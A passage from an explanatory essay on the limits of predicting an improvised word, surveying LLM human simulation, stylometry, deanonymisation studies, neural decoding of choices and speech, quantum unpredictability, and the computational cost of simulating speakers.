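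It's hard to tell from this whether the posts lack the information or the models failed to find it. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's true personality scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 was the best at turning them into matching answers. So for GPT-4, at least, part of the difficulty was inferring personality from the posts. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might infer more from the same posts.

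A twin can write convincing messages and still give a low probability to what the real person wrote, because many people's messages could plausibly have been written by someone else. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) checks for this by comparing the probability a model gives its own messages with the probability it gives those of real users. If the probability is high for its own messages and very low for the real ones, the model is consistent with itself but has not learned how people write.

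### Who is speaking

Language models are far better at identifying who wrote a text than at predicting the writer's next word. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens from the books of a single author. The eight authors included Jane Austen, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. The researchers then tested every model on a book left out of its training data. For all eight authors, and in all ten repetitions of the experiment, the model trained on the book's author predicted it best.

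Those models were poor predictors by ordinary standards, even on the books they had trained on. The researchers stopped training when the average loss on those books reached 3.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for each correct token. The models could still identify the author without error because, as with the random digits, a slight advantage at each step adds up over a long text.

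Stropkay and colleagues also tested which words identify an author. With only content words left in the text, such as nouns and verbs, the models reliably learned the style of six of the eight authors. That number fell to five with only function words, such as "the" and "of", and to three with only the parts of speech. A string of nonsense has no ordinary content words or function words, so it would lack much of what identifies a writer.

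Identification also works on a much larger scale. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on the discussion site Hacker News, after removing names and links. Their system summarises what each account reveals about its owner, finds the most similar candidates, and has a language model choose one or decline to answer. The table gives the share of people it matched correctly when the threshold for answering was set so that 90% of its answers were right. The bits are log₂ of the number of candidates.

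| Candidates | Bits needed to single out one | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 68% |
| 89,000 | 16.4 | 55% |
| 1 million | 19.9 | about 45% (extrapolated) |
| 100 million | 26.6 | about 27% (extrapolated) |

These people had linked their accounts publicly, so they were probably easier to find than someone who wants to stay anonymous. In another test, the researchers split people's Reddit comments into an earlier and a later part, a year apart. The system matched about a third of the people at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000 candidates.

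Picking one Hacker News user out of 89,000 takes 16.4 bits, more than the 12.7 bits the Mind needs for "mongo", so social media text can evidently supply that much information. But these bits identify the person through details such as their job, city and interests, whereas a predictor needs information about the next word.

Identifying one person among eight billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits. Suppose the Mind already has everyone's social media history and lacks only the speaker's name. Learning the name can then lower its total surprisal by at most 33 bits on average, however many words the speaker produces. This is because the mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either, and the name's entropy is at most 33 bits. That could be plenty for a single word, but 100 invented words at 15 bits each total 1,500 bits, and the name would account for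 at most about 2% of them.

The rest would have to come from information in the files about how people improvise words, or from the speaker's state at the time.

### What state the speaker is in

A person's past writing is good evidence of things that change little from day to day, such as their age, native language and favourite topics. But their next word can depend on what they have just heard, what they said a second ago and which sounds happen to be in their mind, and past writing usually provides little evidence of these.

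In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model either a text alone or the text with earlier ones by the same author, and trained a simple classifier to predict facts from the model's internal state. Adding the earlier texts improved predictions of the author's age and occupation, with the occupation score rising from 47.5 to 53.6. It worsened results on all six tasks about the particular text, such as identifying the opinion in a tweet or a review's star rating. For film reviews, the score fell from 58.0 to 55.1.

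The earlier texts did contain information about the author's present opinion, but the model had to learn how to use it. Soni and colleagues trained the model further on writing grouped by author, so that it learned to predict each person's next word from their previous texts. The retrained model beat the original on all eight tasks, with gains of between about half a point and three points on the six text-level tasks.

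A model can also predict the person's state before it predicts their words. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to write down what a user probably believes and feels, and then to write the reply that would follow. This resembles the earlier formula that sums over the speaker's possible states. Across several kinds of online discussion, the trained model scored 16% higher on average than the best alternative. Another language model scored the replies by how well they matched those of real users, so the scores don't measure the probability that the trained model would assign to the users' exact words.

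Recent text helps prediction more than older text, as one would expect if states matter. When Bagrow and colleagues ignored a user's posts from the last four hours, the upper bound on correct guesses fell by 1.4 percentage points. Also ignoring the 20 hours before that lowered it by only another 0.4 points. Part of the effect is probably continuity of topic, because people posting about a football match tend to keep posting about it.

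The speaker in Yudkowsky's example has just said "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa". If any of the text is informative about the speaker's current state, it is probably these three words, because they are only seconds old and come from the same activity as the word to be predicted. The archive would help most if it contained other words the speaker had made up. Suppose it contains ten, and the speaker reuses one of them half the time, with each equally likely. Each would then get a probability of 5%, and if "mongo" was among them, its surprisal would be 4.3 bits.

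### Is text too thin to reveal its causes?

One objection to this idea is that text carries little information about whatever produced it. A CT scan can show a tumour but not which gene mutated, because the image doesn't have the resolution. Similarly, a few words come from an enormously complicated brain, and many different brain states could have produced them. According to this objection, no amount of intelligence would let a predictor work backwards from the text to the brain state.

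*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* gives the objection a precise form. The paper asks how well anyone could recover a speaker's meaning M from an utterance U without its context C, and splits the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a listener who knew the full context. The second is the uncertainty that the context would remove but the words don't. Fano's inequality converts the sum into an upper limit on how often a reader can interpret the text correctly. This limit holds for every possible reader, including one that has learned perfectly from unlimited data.

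The test used nearly 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and they did so in 20% of the lines. The task was to name the pronoun from the line alone. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. A simple rule, which was to give the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guess "I", got 85%, and none of the six models did much better. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so a stronger one might get closer to the ceiling but couldn't exceed it.

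So the objection is right that some causes leave no trace in the text, and that intelligence can't make up for this. The same equation works if M stands for the speaker's state instead of their meaning. But the ceiling depends on how much the text leaves undetermined, which has to be measured case by case. In the paper's artificial languages, the ceiling rose as the words became more informative about the meaning. The paper also deals with single utterances without their context, while the Mind has some of that context from the earlier words and the archive.

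A predictor also doesn't need to recover the whole cause. If two brain states lead to the same probabilities for the next word, the predictor doesn't need to tell them apart. The Mind only needs to know what affects the choice of "mongo", and can be ignorant of nearly everything else in the speaker's head.

A single X-ray, like a single word, is a thin projection, but a CT scanner gets a detailed picture by combining many X-rays taken from different angles while the patient lies still. Combining the words in an archive can similarly reveal the things about a person that stay the same, which is why a few hundred comments can be enough to identify somebody a year later. This doesn't work for the speaker's state when they said "mongo", because that state has passed by the time there are many words to combine.

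Three words are still long enough to hold the information needed to predict a fourth. At 3 bits per speech sound, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa" has an entropy of roughly 65 bits, several times more than the Mind needs for "mongo". No experiment has measured how many of those bits have anything to do with the fourth word.

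## What brain measurements could add, and the noise that limits them

A predictor that could observe the speaker's brain would not have to infer the speaker's state from three nonsense words. How much information a brain measurement adds to the speaker's words and archive depends on when the predictor takes it. Just before the speaker's lips close for the "m" of "mongo", the brain has sent instructions to the muscles, so a good enough measurement should leave almost no uncertainty. Ten seconds earlier, the speaker may not have thought of the word at all. Neuroscientists have tested how far in advance they can predict a choice from brain activity, mostly with choices between two simple movements.

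### Predicting a simple movement

The neuroscientist Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) let people press a left or right button whenever they liked while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked blood oxygen in their brains as a sign of activity. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, people also reported when they had made each decision. A program learned which patterns of activity came before left and right presses, then predicted presses it had not been trained on.

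The program predicted people's decisions correctly 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, up to seven seconds before they reported being aware of deciding, according to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*. The earliest predictions came from the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) examined this region again with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*.

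Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that his key-press program reached about 70% without a scanner. A 60% hit rate removes only 0.03 bits of the one bit of uncertainty in a two-way choice, compared with 0.12 bits at 70%. Comparing the program with the scans is a little unfair, because Soon and colleagues left long gaps between presses, and the runs of same-button presses looked like those of independent choices, which would give a key-press program fewer patterns to use. Aaronson suggests trying both methods on the same presses, which would show how much the scan adds to a record of past choices.

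Electrodes inside the skull give a much cleaner signal than sensors outside it. Doctors sometimes implant them in people with epilepsy to plan surgery, and some of these patients take part in experiments. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, recorded single neurons while patients moved at a time of their own choosing. From the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, the researchers could predict a patient's decision to move with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient reported making it.

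This predicted when a patient would move. The neurons also carried some information about which hand the patient would use. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* notes that firing rose more on the side of the brain opposite the hand that moved.

Maoz, Ye and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset*, predicted which hand a patient would raise during a live game. Patients played the experimenter at matching pennies, the game that Hagelbarger's and Shannon's machines played. After a five-second countdown, both players raised a hand, and the patient won ten cents if the hands were different. Half a second before the signal to move, a computer analysed the patient's brain activity and played a tone in the experimenter's left or right ear to indicate which hand he should raise.

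The computer was right 72% of the time for one patient and 63% for the other. It could use only ten electrodes at once, so the researchers also ran recordings from seven patients through a version that used up to 30. Close to the signal, this version was right 83% of the time, which removes 0.34 bits of uncertainty. When the 30% of trials with the least confident predictions were skipped, it was right on 92% of the rest. More than four seconds before the signal, its accuracy was about 65%.

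The table compares these results with those of the speech decoders described below. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words, so lower is better.

| Experiment | Measurement | Target | Lead time | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues | fMRI | Left or right button | Up to 7 s before reported awareness | 55–60% right | 50% |
| Fried and colleagues | Single neurons | Whether a decision to move is coming | 0.7 s before reported awareness | Over 80% right | 50% |
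| Maoz and colleagues, live | Electrodes inside the skull | Left or right hand | 0.5 s before the signal to move | 68% right | 50% |
| Maoz and colleagues, recordings | Electrodes inside the skull | Left or right hand | Close to the signal to move | 83% right | 50% |
| Kunz and colleagues, single words | Electrodes in motor cortex | One of 7 words on a screen | None | 73% right (one person) | 14.3% |
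| Kunz and colleagues, small vocabulary | Electrodes in motor cortex | Given sentences, 50 words | None | 14–33% word error rate | Not reported |
| Kunz and colleagues, large vocabulary | Electrodes in motor cortex | Given sentences, 125,000 words | None | 26–54% word error rate | Not reported |

The studies in the table measure lead time from different events. Soon and Fried counted back from when people said they became aware of deciding, which is hard to report accurately. Maoz counted back from the signal to move. The patients in the game had five seconds to think, so many of them had probably picked a hand before the computer made its prediction. The 83% may therefore partly measure how well the system detects a choice already made.

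Nobody in these experiments chose a word, but there is some evidence that choosing one involves the same brain regions. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* describes an experiment in which people chose either a word to say or a finger to lift. In both cases, blood flow increased in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain. In a later experiment, Soon and colleagues predicted whether people would choose to add or subtract two numbers, so early signals are not limited to plans for moving a hand. But researchers can know where the brain makes a choice without knowing which of a million words it will choose.

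### Decoding a word that the speaker has already chosen

Speech decoders distinguish between far more than two options, but the person already knows what they are going to say. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether small electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls speech movements could detect words that people only imagined saying. The four participants had lost intelligible speech through a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

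In the simplest test, a screen showed one of seven words and the participant imagined saying it. A decoder identified one participant's imagined words 73% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. When three participants imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

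Picking one word out of 125,000 equally likely ones takes 17 bits, more than the 15-bit baseline for "mongo", but the electrodes don't have to supply all of them. The decoder estimates which speech sounds the person is imagining, and a language model works out which words those sounds are likely to form, relying on the fact that ordinary sentences are fairly predictable. The language model would be little help with "Morvelkainen", which isn't in its vocabulary, so the decoder would have to get nearly every sound right from brain activity alone. Kunz and colleagues chose common English words for the seven-word test partly because people may have less accurate plans for pronouncing nonsense words.

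The participants also saw the sentences before they imagined saying them, so the results don't show that anyone could have predicted what they would choose to say. When the researchers asked people to think freely, for example about a favourite film quote, most of the decoded text was gibberish.

The researchers had more success with a counting task. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen, without being told to count silently in words. The decoder, restricted to number words, produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. In a memory task, one participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows before moving a joystick. During the wait, the electrodes picked up information about each of the three directions, probably because she was repeating the words to herself.

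So a decoder might be able to read "mongo" if the speaker had chosen it and was waiting to say it. This would still count as a prediction, but it couldn't come before the speaker chose the word. If the speaker thinks of "mongo" while saying "ringa", that may be only about half a second before saying it. To predict the word any earlier, the Mind would have to observe the state that leads to the choice and work out which word it will produce.

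A decoder might also report words that the speaker considers and rejects, such as "mango" when the speaker silently tries it before settling on "mongo". Kunz and colleagues found that imagining, hearing and reading a word produce similar patterns in these areas. The average level of activity did differ between imagined and attempted speech, which could help a decoder tell which candidate the speaker is about to say aloud.

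A 2026 paper, *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, describes similar work without surgery. Using a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields, researchers could distinguish five imagined phrases considerably better than chance. As with the seven words, they knew the options in advance.

### Fluctuations that settle a decision

Brain activity can precede a decision without showing that the brain has already decided. On average, a slow build-up called the readiness potential appears in electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) before a person makes a voluntary movement. Libet's experiments made it famous because it started before people said they had decided to move. Aaronson notes that those experiments didn't establish how often the build-up appeared without a movement following it. Anyone using the build-up to predict movements would need to know this, because a signal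 that often appears without a movement produces many false alarms.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, proposed a different explanation of the build-up. In their model, a person moves when a level of activity x reaches a threshold. Over a short time Δt, the level changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a steady push that comes from the general intention to move at some point, and k is a leak that pulls x back down. Without noise, x would rise to I/k and stay there. If the threshold is slightly higher than I/k, a random fluctuation has to carry x over it. Schurger and colleagues had people move at any time they liked after a delay of several seconds, so the push to move at any particular moment was weak.

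The build-up appears when researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them. This selects moments when the activity has just drifted up to the threshold, so the average rises even if the movement wasn't planned in advance. Similarly, averaging the sea level before every wave that tops a harbour wall would show the water rising, although most of the sea's rises never reach the top.

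Schurger and colleagues tested the model in a second experiment by interrupting people at unpredictable times and asking for a quick response. If brain activity drifts up and down by itself, as the model assumes, people should respond fastest when it is already high. The fast responses followed a slow build-up that began well before the interruption, even when people weren't preparing to move at that moment.

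EEG signals become less variable from one trial to the next before a self-initiated action. An accumulator model can reproduce this only by assuming that the noise decreases before the action, so some preparation could be occurring in addition to spontaneous drift.

The leak limits how early a predictor can use a fluctuation. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.5 per second and the predictor has an exact measurement of x. Ignoring the threshold, a deviation from the usual level shrinks on average to 37% of its size after two seconds and to 3% after seven. By then, new noise has almost entirely replaced the measured fluctuation. The predictor could still estimate how likely the person is to move in any given second, but the measurement would hardly improve that estimate.

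The model explains when people move, not which of several options they choose. But if candidate words compete in a similar way, with the activity for each drifting until one reaches a threshold, an early measurement would show which words are ahead but not which one will be chosen. The 60% accuracy in Soon's experiment could have a similar explanation. People may have leaned slightly towards one button several seconds beforehand, with later fluctuations reversing that lean 40% of the time. In that case, even a perfect scan at that moment would be right only 60% of the time. Alternatively, the choice may already have been nearly certain and the scanner too blurry to show it, which would produce the same accuracy figure.

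### How small errors grow

Fluctuations in brain activity are hard to predict partly because the brain can magnify tiny differences. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimated that one extra spike in one neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. A predictor that missed a single spike would soon be wrong about many others.

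When small differences grow into large ones, physicists speak of sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In the simplest case, an error doubles at regular intervals. To keep the final error within a tolerable size, a predictor needs to start with

starting error = tolerable error / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The table shows how many times more precise the starting measurement must be than the final prediction. Both doubling times are assumptions, and so is the constant rate of doubling. Aaronson lists the true rate for the human brain as an open question.

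| Lead time | Errors double every 200 ms | Errors double every 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 6 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 second | 32 times | 1 million times |
| 3 seconds | 33,000 times | 10¹⁸ times |
| 7 seconds | 34 billion times | 10⁴² times |

If errors double every 50 milliseconds, making a measurement 1,000 times more precise extends the prediction by only half a second. To predict a neuron's voltage one second ahead to within one millivolt, the predictor would need to measure it to about a billionth of a volt. One ion crossing the membrane of a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, a plausible value, changes the voltage by 1.6 billionths of a volt, so the predictor would have to track individual ions. If errors doubled every 200 milliseconds instead, measuring the voltage to within 0.03 millivolts would be enough.

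London and colleagues concluded that, because the noise is so high, the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire and not on the exact timing of each spike. One extra spike makes little difference to the average over thousands of neurons. If the cortex does rely on firing rates, a predictor could be wrong about nearly every spike and still be right about what the person does, as long as one option is much more likely than the others. Made-up words are harder to predict because the speaker has little reason to prefer "mongo" to many alternatives, so a small fluctuation might decide between them.

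Sensitive dependence also hinders near-perfect prediction much more than calibration. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, because the forecast already averages over a huge number of possible histories. A 20% forecast for "mongo" could be similarly stable. Aaronson suspects that brains may sometimes differ from the weather, because when a neuron is on the edge of firing, one microscopic change might alter the probability itself.

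### Aaronson's argument from quantum mechanics

Classical physics sets no fundamental limit on how precisely a predictor could measure a brain without disturbing it. Quantum mechanics does set one, and Aaronson uses a five-premise argument to explore whether it could make some human choices unpredictable to any machine.

1. Predicting a person requires knowing their starting state as well as the laws of physics, and the predictor has to learn that state without destroying the person.
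2. No physical process can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one generally changes it.
3. Some quantum states influence human choices, because the brain magnifies microscopic differences.
4. The predictor can't work out all of those states from other things it could safely measure.
5. Nobody has an objective way to assign probabilities to the states that remain unknown.

If all five are true, a person makes some choices that no machine could predict, or even give reliable probabilities for, while leaving the person intact.

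The ban on copying, called the no-cloning theorem, has a short proof. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a combination of two states, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine could copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine would turn the qubit into

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

Two independent copies of the original would instead be

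α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are the same only when α or β is zero, so the machine fails whenever both are nonzero. Measuring the qubit doesn't help either, because it gives a single bit and loses the rest of the information about α and β.

For a quantum state to influence a choice, the brain has to magnify its effect. Aaronson imagines a single photon altering the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the gates that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons follow. This would have to happen quickly enough to affect the choice, and he suggests that ten seconds would be fine for the argument but a year would not. The photon must also have no other large-scale effects, or the predictor could learn about it by measuring those.

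The hardest premise to satisfy is probably that the predictor can't learn the state in some other way. If the photon came from a laser, the predictor could measure the laser's settings without disturbing them and calculate the photon's state. Aaronson therefore needs states, which he calls freebits, whose history goes back to the early universe without passing through anything like the laser. One candidate is the cosmic background radiation, which has been travelling since roughly 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But he raises the objection that somebody deep in a mine would be shielded from it, and it would be odd if going underground made a person predictable.

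The final premise separates freebits from ordinary randomness. Quantum mechanics gives exact probabilities for every measurement of a known state, as it does for radioactive decay, but a predictor that doesn't know the state may have no agreed probabilities to use. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Aaronson's example is the chance that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Reasonable people can disagree about that chance without either side making a mistake.

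Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the whole picture. He claims only that it is consistent with known physics and that experiments could count against it, such as by showing that the brain magnifies quantum events too slowly.

Near-perfect prediction could fail even if there are no freebits. If ordinary quantum randomness regularly decides which word comes next, a predictor can't give the right word a probability of 0.99 every time, however much information it has. Its forecasts could still be calibrated, and 20% for "mongo" might be the best forecast that physics allows. With freebits, even that forecast might be impossible, because there would be no objective probability for the Mind to find.

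### Might the brain ignore such detail?

Aaronson also gives the main reply to his argument, which is that the brain may have a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale features that contain everything relevant to memory and thought. The connections between neurons and how strong they are might be enough. Anyone can predict a pocket calculator's answer without knowing the positions of its electrons, because it is built to give the same answer wherever they are. If the brain works like this, the no-cloning theorem wouldn't prevent a predictor from copying the relevant features.

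According to the reply, microscopic events can affect this layer, but only as a source of random numbers with known probabilities. That rules out freebits but does not make people perfectly predictable, just as nobody could know in advance what answers a calculator with a random-number generator would give.

Aaronson illustrates this with a computer program that passes for human in conversation and breaks ties between roughly equal options using the movements of a gerbil in a box. A predictor with a copy of the program could anticipate all its reasoned answers, but would also have to predict the gerbil to know how the program would break a tie. Making up words may consist largely of choosing between roughly equal options like these.

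Neuroscientists have not settled whether quantum events play such a role. Aaronson quotes Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness of neurons comes from quantum fluctuations and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules. Haim Sompolinsky doubts that microscopic fluctuations matter to thinking, but he accepts that we can't yet rule it out.

### Noise that better measurement could remove

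Some of the errors in the decoding experiments came from the equipment. When Maoz and colleagues analysed more electrodes, accuracy half a second before the signal rose from 72% to 81% for one of the two patients in the live game and from 63% to 90% for the other. The live system had missed information that was already in the recordings, though the second patient's live figure was low partly because the researchers had not tuned the system to that patient. Blurry scans, slow blood-flow signals and neurons without an electrode nearby also add uncertainty that a better instrument could reduce.

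The predictor may also miss events outside the brain. If a door slams after the measurement and startles the speaker into choosing another word, a better brain scan wouldn't have helped predict the change, but monitoring the speaker's surroundings might have.

The jostling of molecules is harder to classify. To the extent that it follows classical physics, measuring the molecules more precisely would make their effects predictable for longer, and Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the position and motion of every particle, could predict them all. A real instrument has to gather the information without heating, cutting or otherwise changing the brain, and the precision it needs grows exponentially with how far ahead the prediction reaches.

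No improvement in measurement would remove the randomness of quantum outcomes. Even someone who knew the probabilities exactly could not tell which outcome would occur. Entangled particles give linked measurement results even when they are far apart, and experiments on them rule out undiscovered facts that determine each outcome, unless influences travel faster than light or the particles are correlated in advance with the experimenters' choices of what to measure.

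How much quantum noise limits prediction depends on how often it changes the word. If it did so once in 10,000 trials, a probability of 0.99 would still be possible. If it did so in 5% of trials, no predictor could be right more than about 95% of the time at that lead time. Nobody knows the figure, and it would be hard to measure directly, because researchers can't return a speaker to exactly the same state and let them choose again. They could keep improving their instruments and see whether accuracy levels off, but a plateau might only mean that all the instruments missed the same thing.

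## How much computation the prediction would take

Suppose the predictor already has all the evidence it will get: three made-up words, an archive of old posts and a general knowledge of people. It still has to compute a probability for "mongo" from this evidence before the speaker goes on. The most direct way is to simulate possible speakers and keep the ones who say the same three words.

The predictor carries out the earlier sum over hidden states by trying candidates, each a possible speaker in a possible state. It weights each candidate by how likely that speaker was to say the three words, then simulates what each one says next. The forecast for "mongo" is the share of the total weight held by candidates who say it.

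### Weighing the candidates

In a simple model, a speaker can be in only two states. In the first, the speaker is stuck on words like "ringa", with two syllables and "ng" in the middle, and is equally likely to say any of the 500 words of that form. In the second, the speaker isn't limited to that form, and "ringa" and "mongo" each have the baseline probability of one in 33,000. Before hearing "ringa", the predictor assigns the second state a higher probability.

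| State | Probability before "ringa" | Chance of saying "ringa" | Product | Probability after "ringa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck on the form | 1% | 1 in 500 | 0.00002 | 40% |
| Anything goes | 99% | 1 in 33,000 | 0.00003 | 60% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the two. The forecast for "mongo" is then 40% of 1/500 plus 60% of 1/33,000, or about 1/1,200. Before "ringa", the forecast was 1/20,000, so that word lowered the surprisal of "mongo" from 14.3 bits to 10.3.

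This was easy because the table gives each candidate's chance of saying "ringa". Nobody has a formula for that chance when the candidate is a detailed model of a brain, so the predictor may have to run the model many times and count how often it says "ringa".

### Counting the runs

If each word again has a probability of one in a million, a simulated speaker has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of saying all three right words, so finding one match by chance would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

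Checking after each word takes far less computation. The predictor starts a million simulated speakers, of which one, on average, says "Morvelkainen". It makes a million copies of that speaker, has each say a second word, and keeps whichever says "bloombla". Then it does the same for "ringa". The total is 3 million one-word runs, because the numbers of runs for each word are added instead of multiplied. Statisticians call this method a particle filter, and engineers use it to track moving objects from noisy signals.

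These counts are averages. A million runs will produce no match 37% of the time, and the chance of matching all three words with a million runs each is about one in four, so a sensible predictor would start with several million runs per word. One in a million is also a high estimate for "Morvelkainen". The sound-pattern estimate was around one in a billion, at which the first word alone would take a billion runs.

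Filtering after every speech sound would take even less computation. At 3 bits per sound, about one run in eight gets the next sound right. The three words have around 22 sounds, so fewer than 200 runs might be enough. But this only works if the speaker makes up words a sound at a time. If the speaker settles on a whole word before starting to say it, copies of a run made after the first sound will all finish the same word.

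The word-by-word filter can fail for the same reason. Suppose the speaker's state at the start fixes all four words. A million exact copies of the speaker who said "Morvelkainen" will then all say the same second word, which is almost certainly not "bloombla". The predictor has to go back to trying about 10¹⁸ different starting states. Even after finding one that fits the first three words, it can't be sure of the fourth, because other starting states may produce the same three words and a different fourth one.

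At the other extreme, each word might come from fresh noise that has nothing to do with the words before. The copies then diverge, and the filter finds a match in 3 million runs, but the match doesn't improve the prediction. A simulated speaker who happened to say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa" is no more likely to say "mongo" next than one who said something else, so the predictor would do just as well using the baseline without the search.

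So the filter is only worth running when something about the speaker lasts from word to word and the rest varies. In the two-state example, the speaker's liking for "ng" was the part that lasted. The experiments on random digits and key presses suggest that some of what shapes real improvisation lasts in this way, but not much.

### Why one survivor is a poor sample

The predictor needs more than one match, because each survivor gives only one next word. If the true chance of "mongo" is 20%, a survivor will say it one time in five. A predictor that relied on one survivor would put all its probability on that survivor's word and usually be wrong. When it was wrong, its surprisal would be infinite, because it had given the actual word zero probability.

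With 100 independent survivors, the predictor can estimate a 20% chance to within about four percentage points. Getting that many survivors takes around 300 million runs with filtering, or 10²⁰ without. But 100 survivors are too few to estimate the chances of unlikely words. If "mongo" has a chance of one in 33,000, it will almost never appear among them, and the predictor has to use the baseline for any word that doesn't appear.

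Running the same survivor forward 100 times takes much less computation. It shows how the next word varies for a speaker in that exact state, but not for speakers in other states that fit the three words equally well. The particle filter has a milder form of this weakness. By the third word, all its survivors may be copies of the one simulated speaker who said "Morvelkainen", so they share whatever lasting traits the predictor gave that speaker. A hundred such copies are less informative than a hundred independently simulated speakers who said the same three words.

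Better guesses would help more than faster runs. If the predictor could look at "ringa" and propose states that produce it one time in ten, it would need ten runs for that word instead of a million. If it proposed a state several times too often, it would have to lower that state's weight by the same factor. Good guesses may not be available for every problem. Nobody knows a method much better than blind trial for finding the input to a cryptographic hash, for example.

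### What one run costs

Researchers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the tasks a brain does.

The estimate starts from the signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another, and each receives about 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. In the simplest model, each event requires one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. After allowing for learning and more complicated processing inside neurons, Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance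 that the task requires more than 10²¹.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) considers a more demanding task, simulating the inner workings of a particular brain. Its estimates, as reproduced in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, are 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a detailed model of the neurons' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ if the model also includes the chemistry of metabolism. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees expected the necessary level to fall between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. Carlsmith warns that attendees of such a workshop are not a neutral sample. He also suspects that the 10¹⁸ estimate contains an arithmetic error, since 10¹⁵ components at 10 operations each, updated 1,000 times per second, would require 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

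Later accounts of the full range disagree. Carlsmith gives it as 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³, where the top figure is for tracking individual molecules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, apparently leaving out the single-molecule level. It calls the requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail matters.

The table shows how long the search for one survivor would take on El Capitan, a supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues put at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The times are based on the assumptions that a speaker takes one second per word, that blind trial runs every simulated speaker for all three words, and that the machine always works at full speed.

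| Estimate for one simulated speaker | FLOP/s | Filtering (3 million seconds of speech) | Blind trial (3 × 10¹⁸ seconds of speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 17 seconds | 550,000 years |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 29 minutes | 55 million years |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 2 days | 5.5 billion years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 20 days | 55 billion years |
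| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | 550 years | 550 trillion years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10²⁵ | 550,000 years | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ | 5.5 × 10²³ years | 5.5 × 10³⁵ years |

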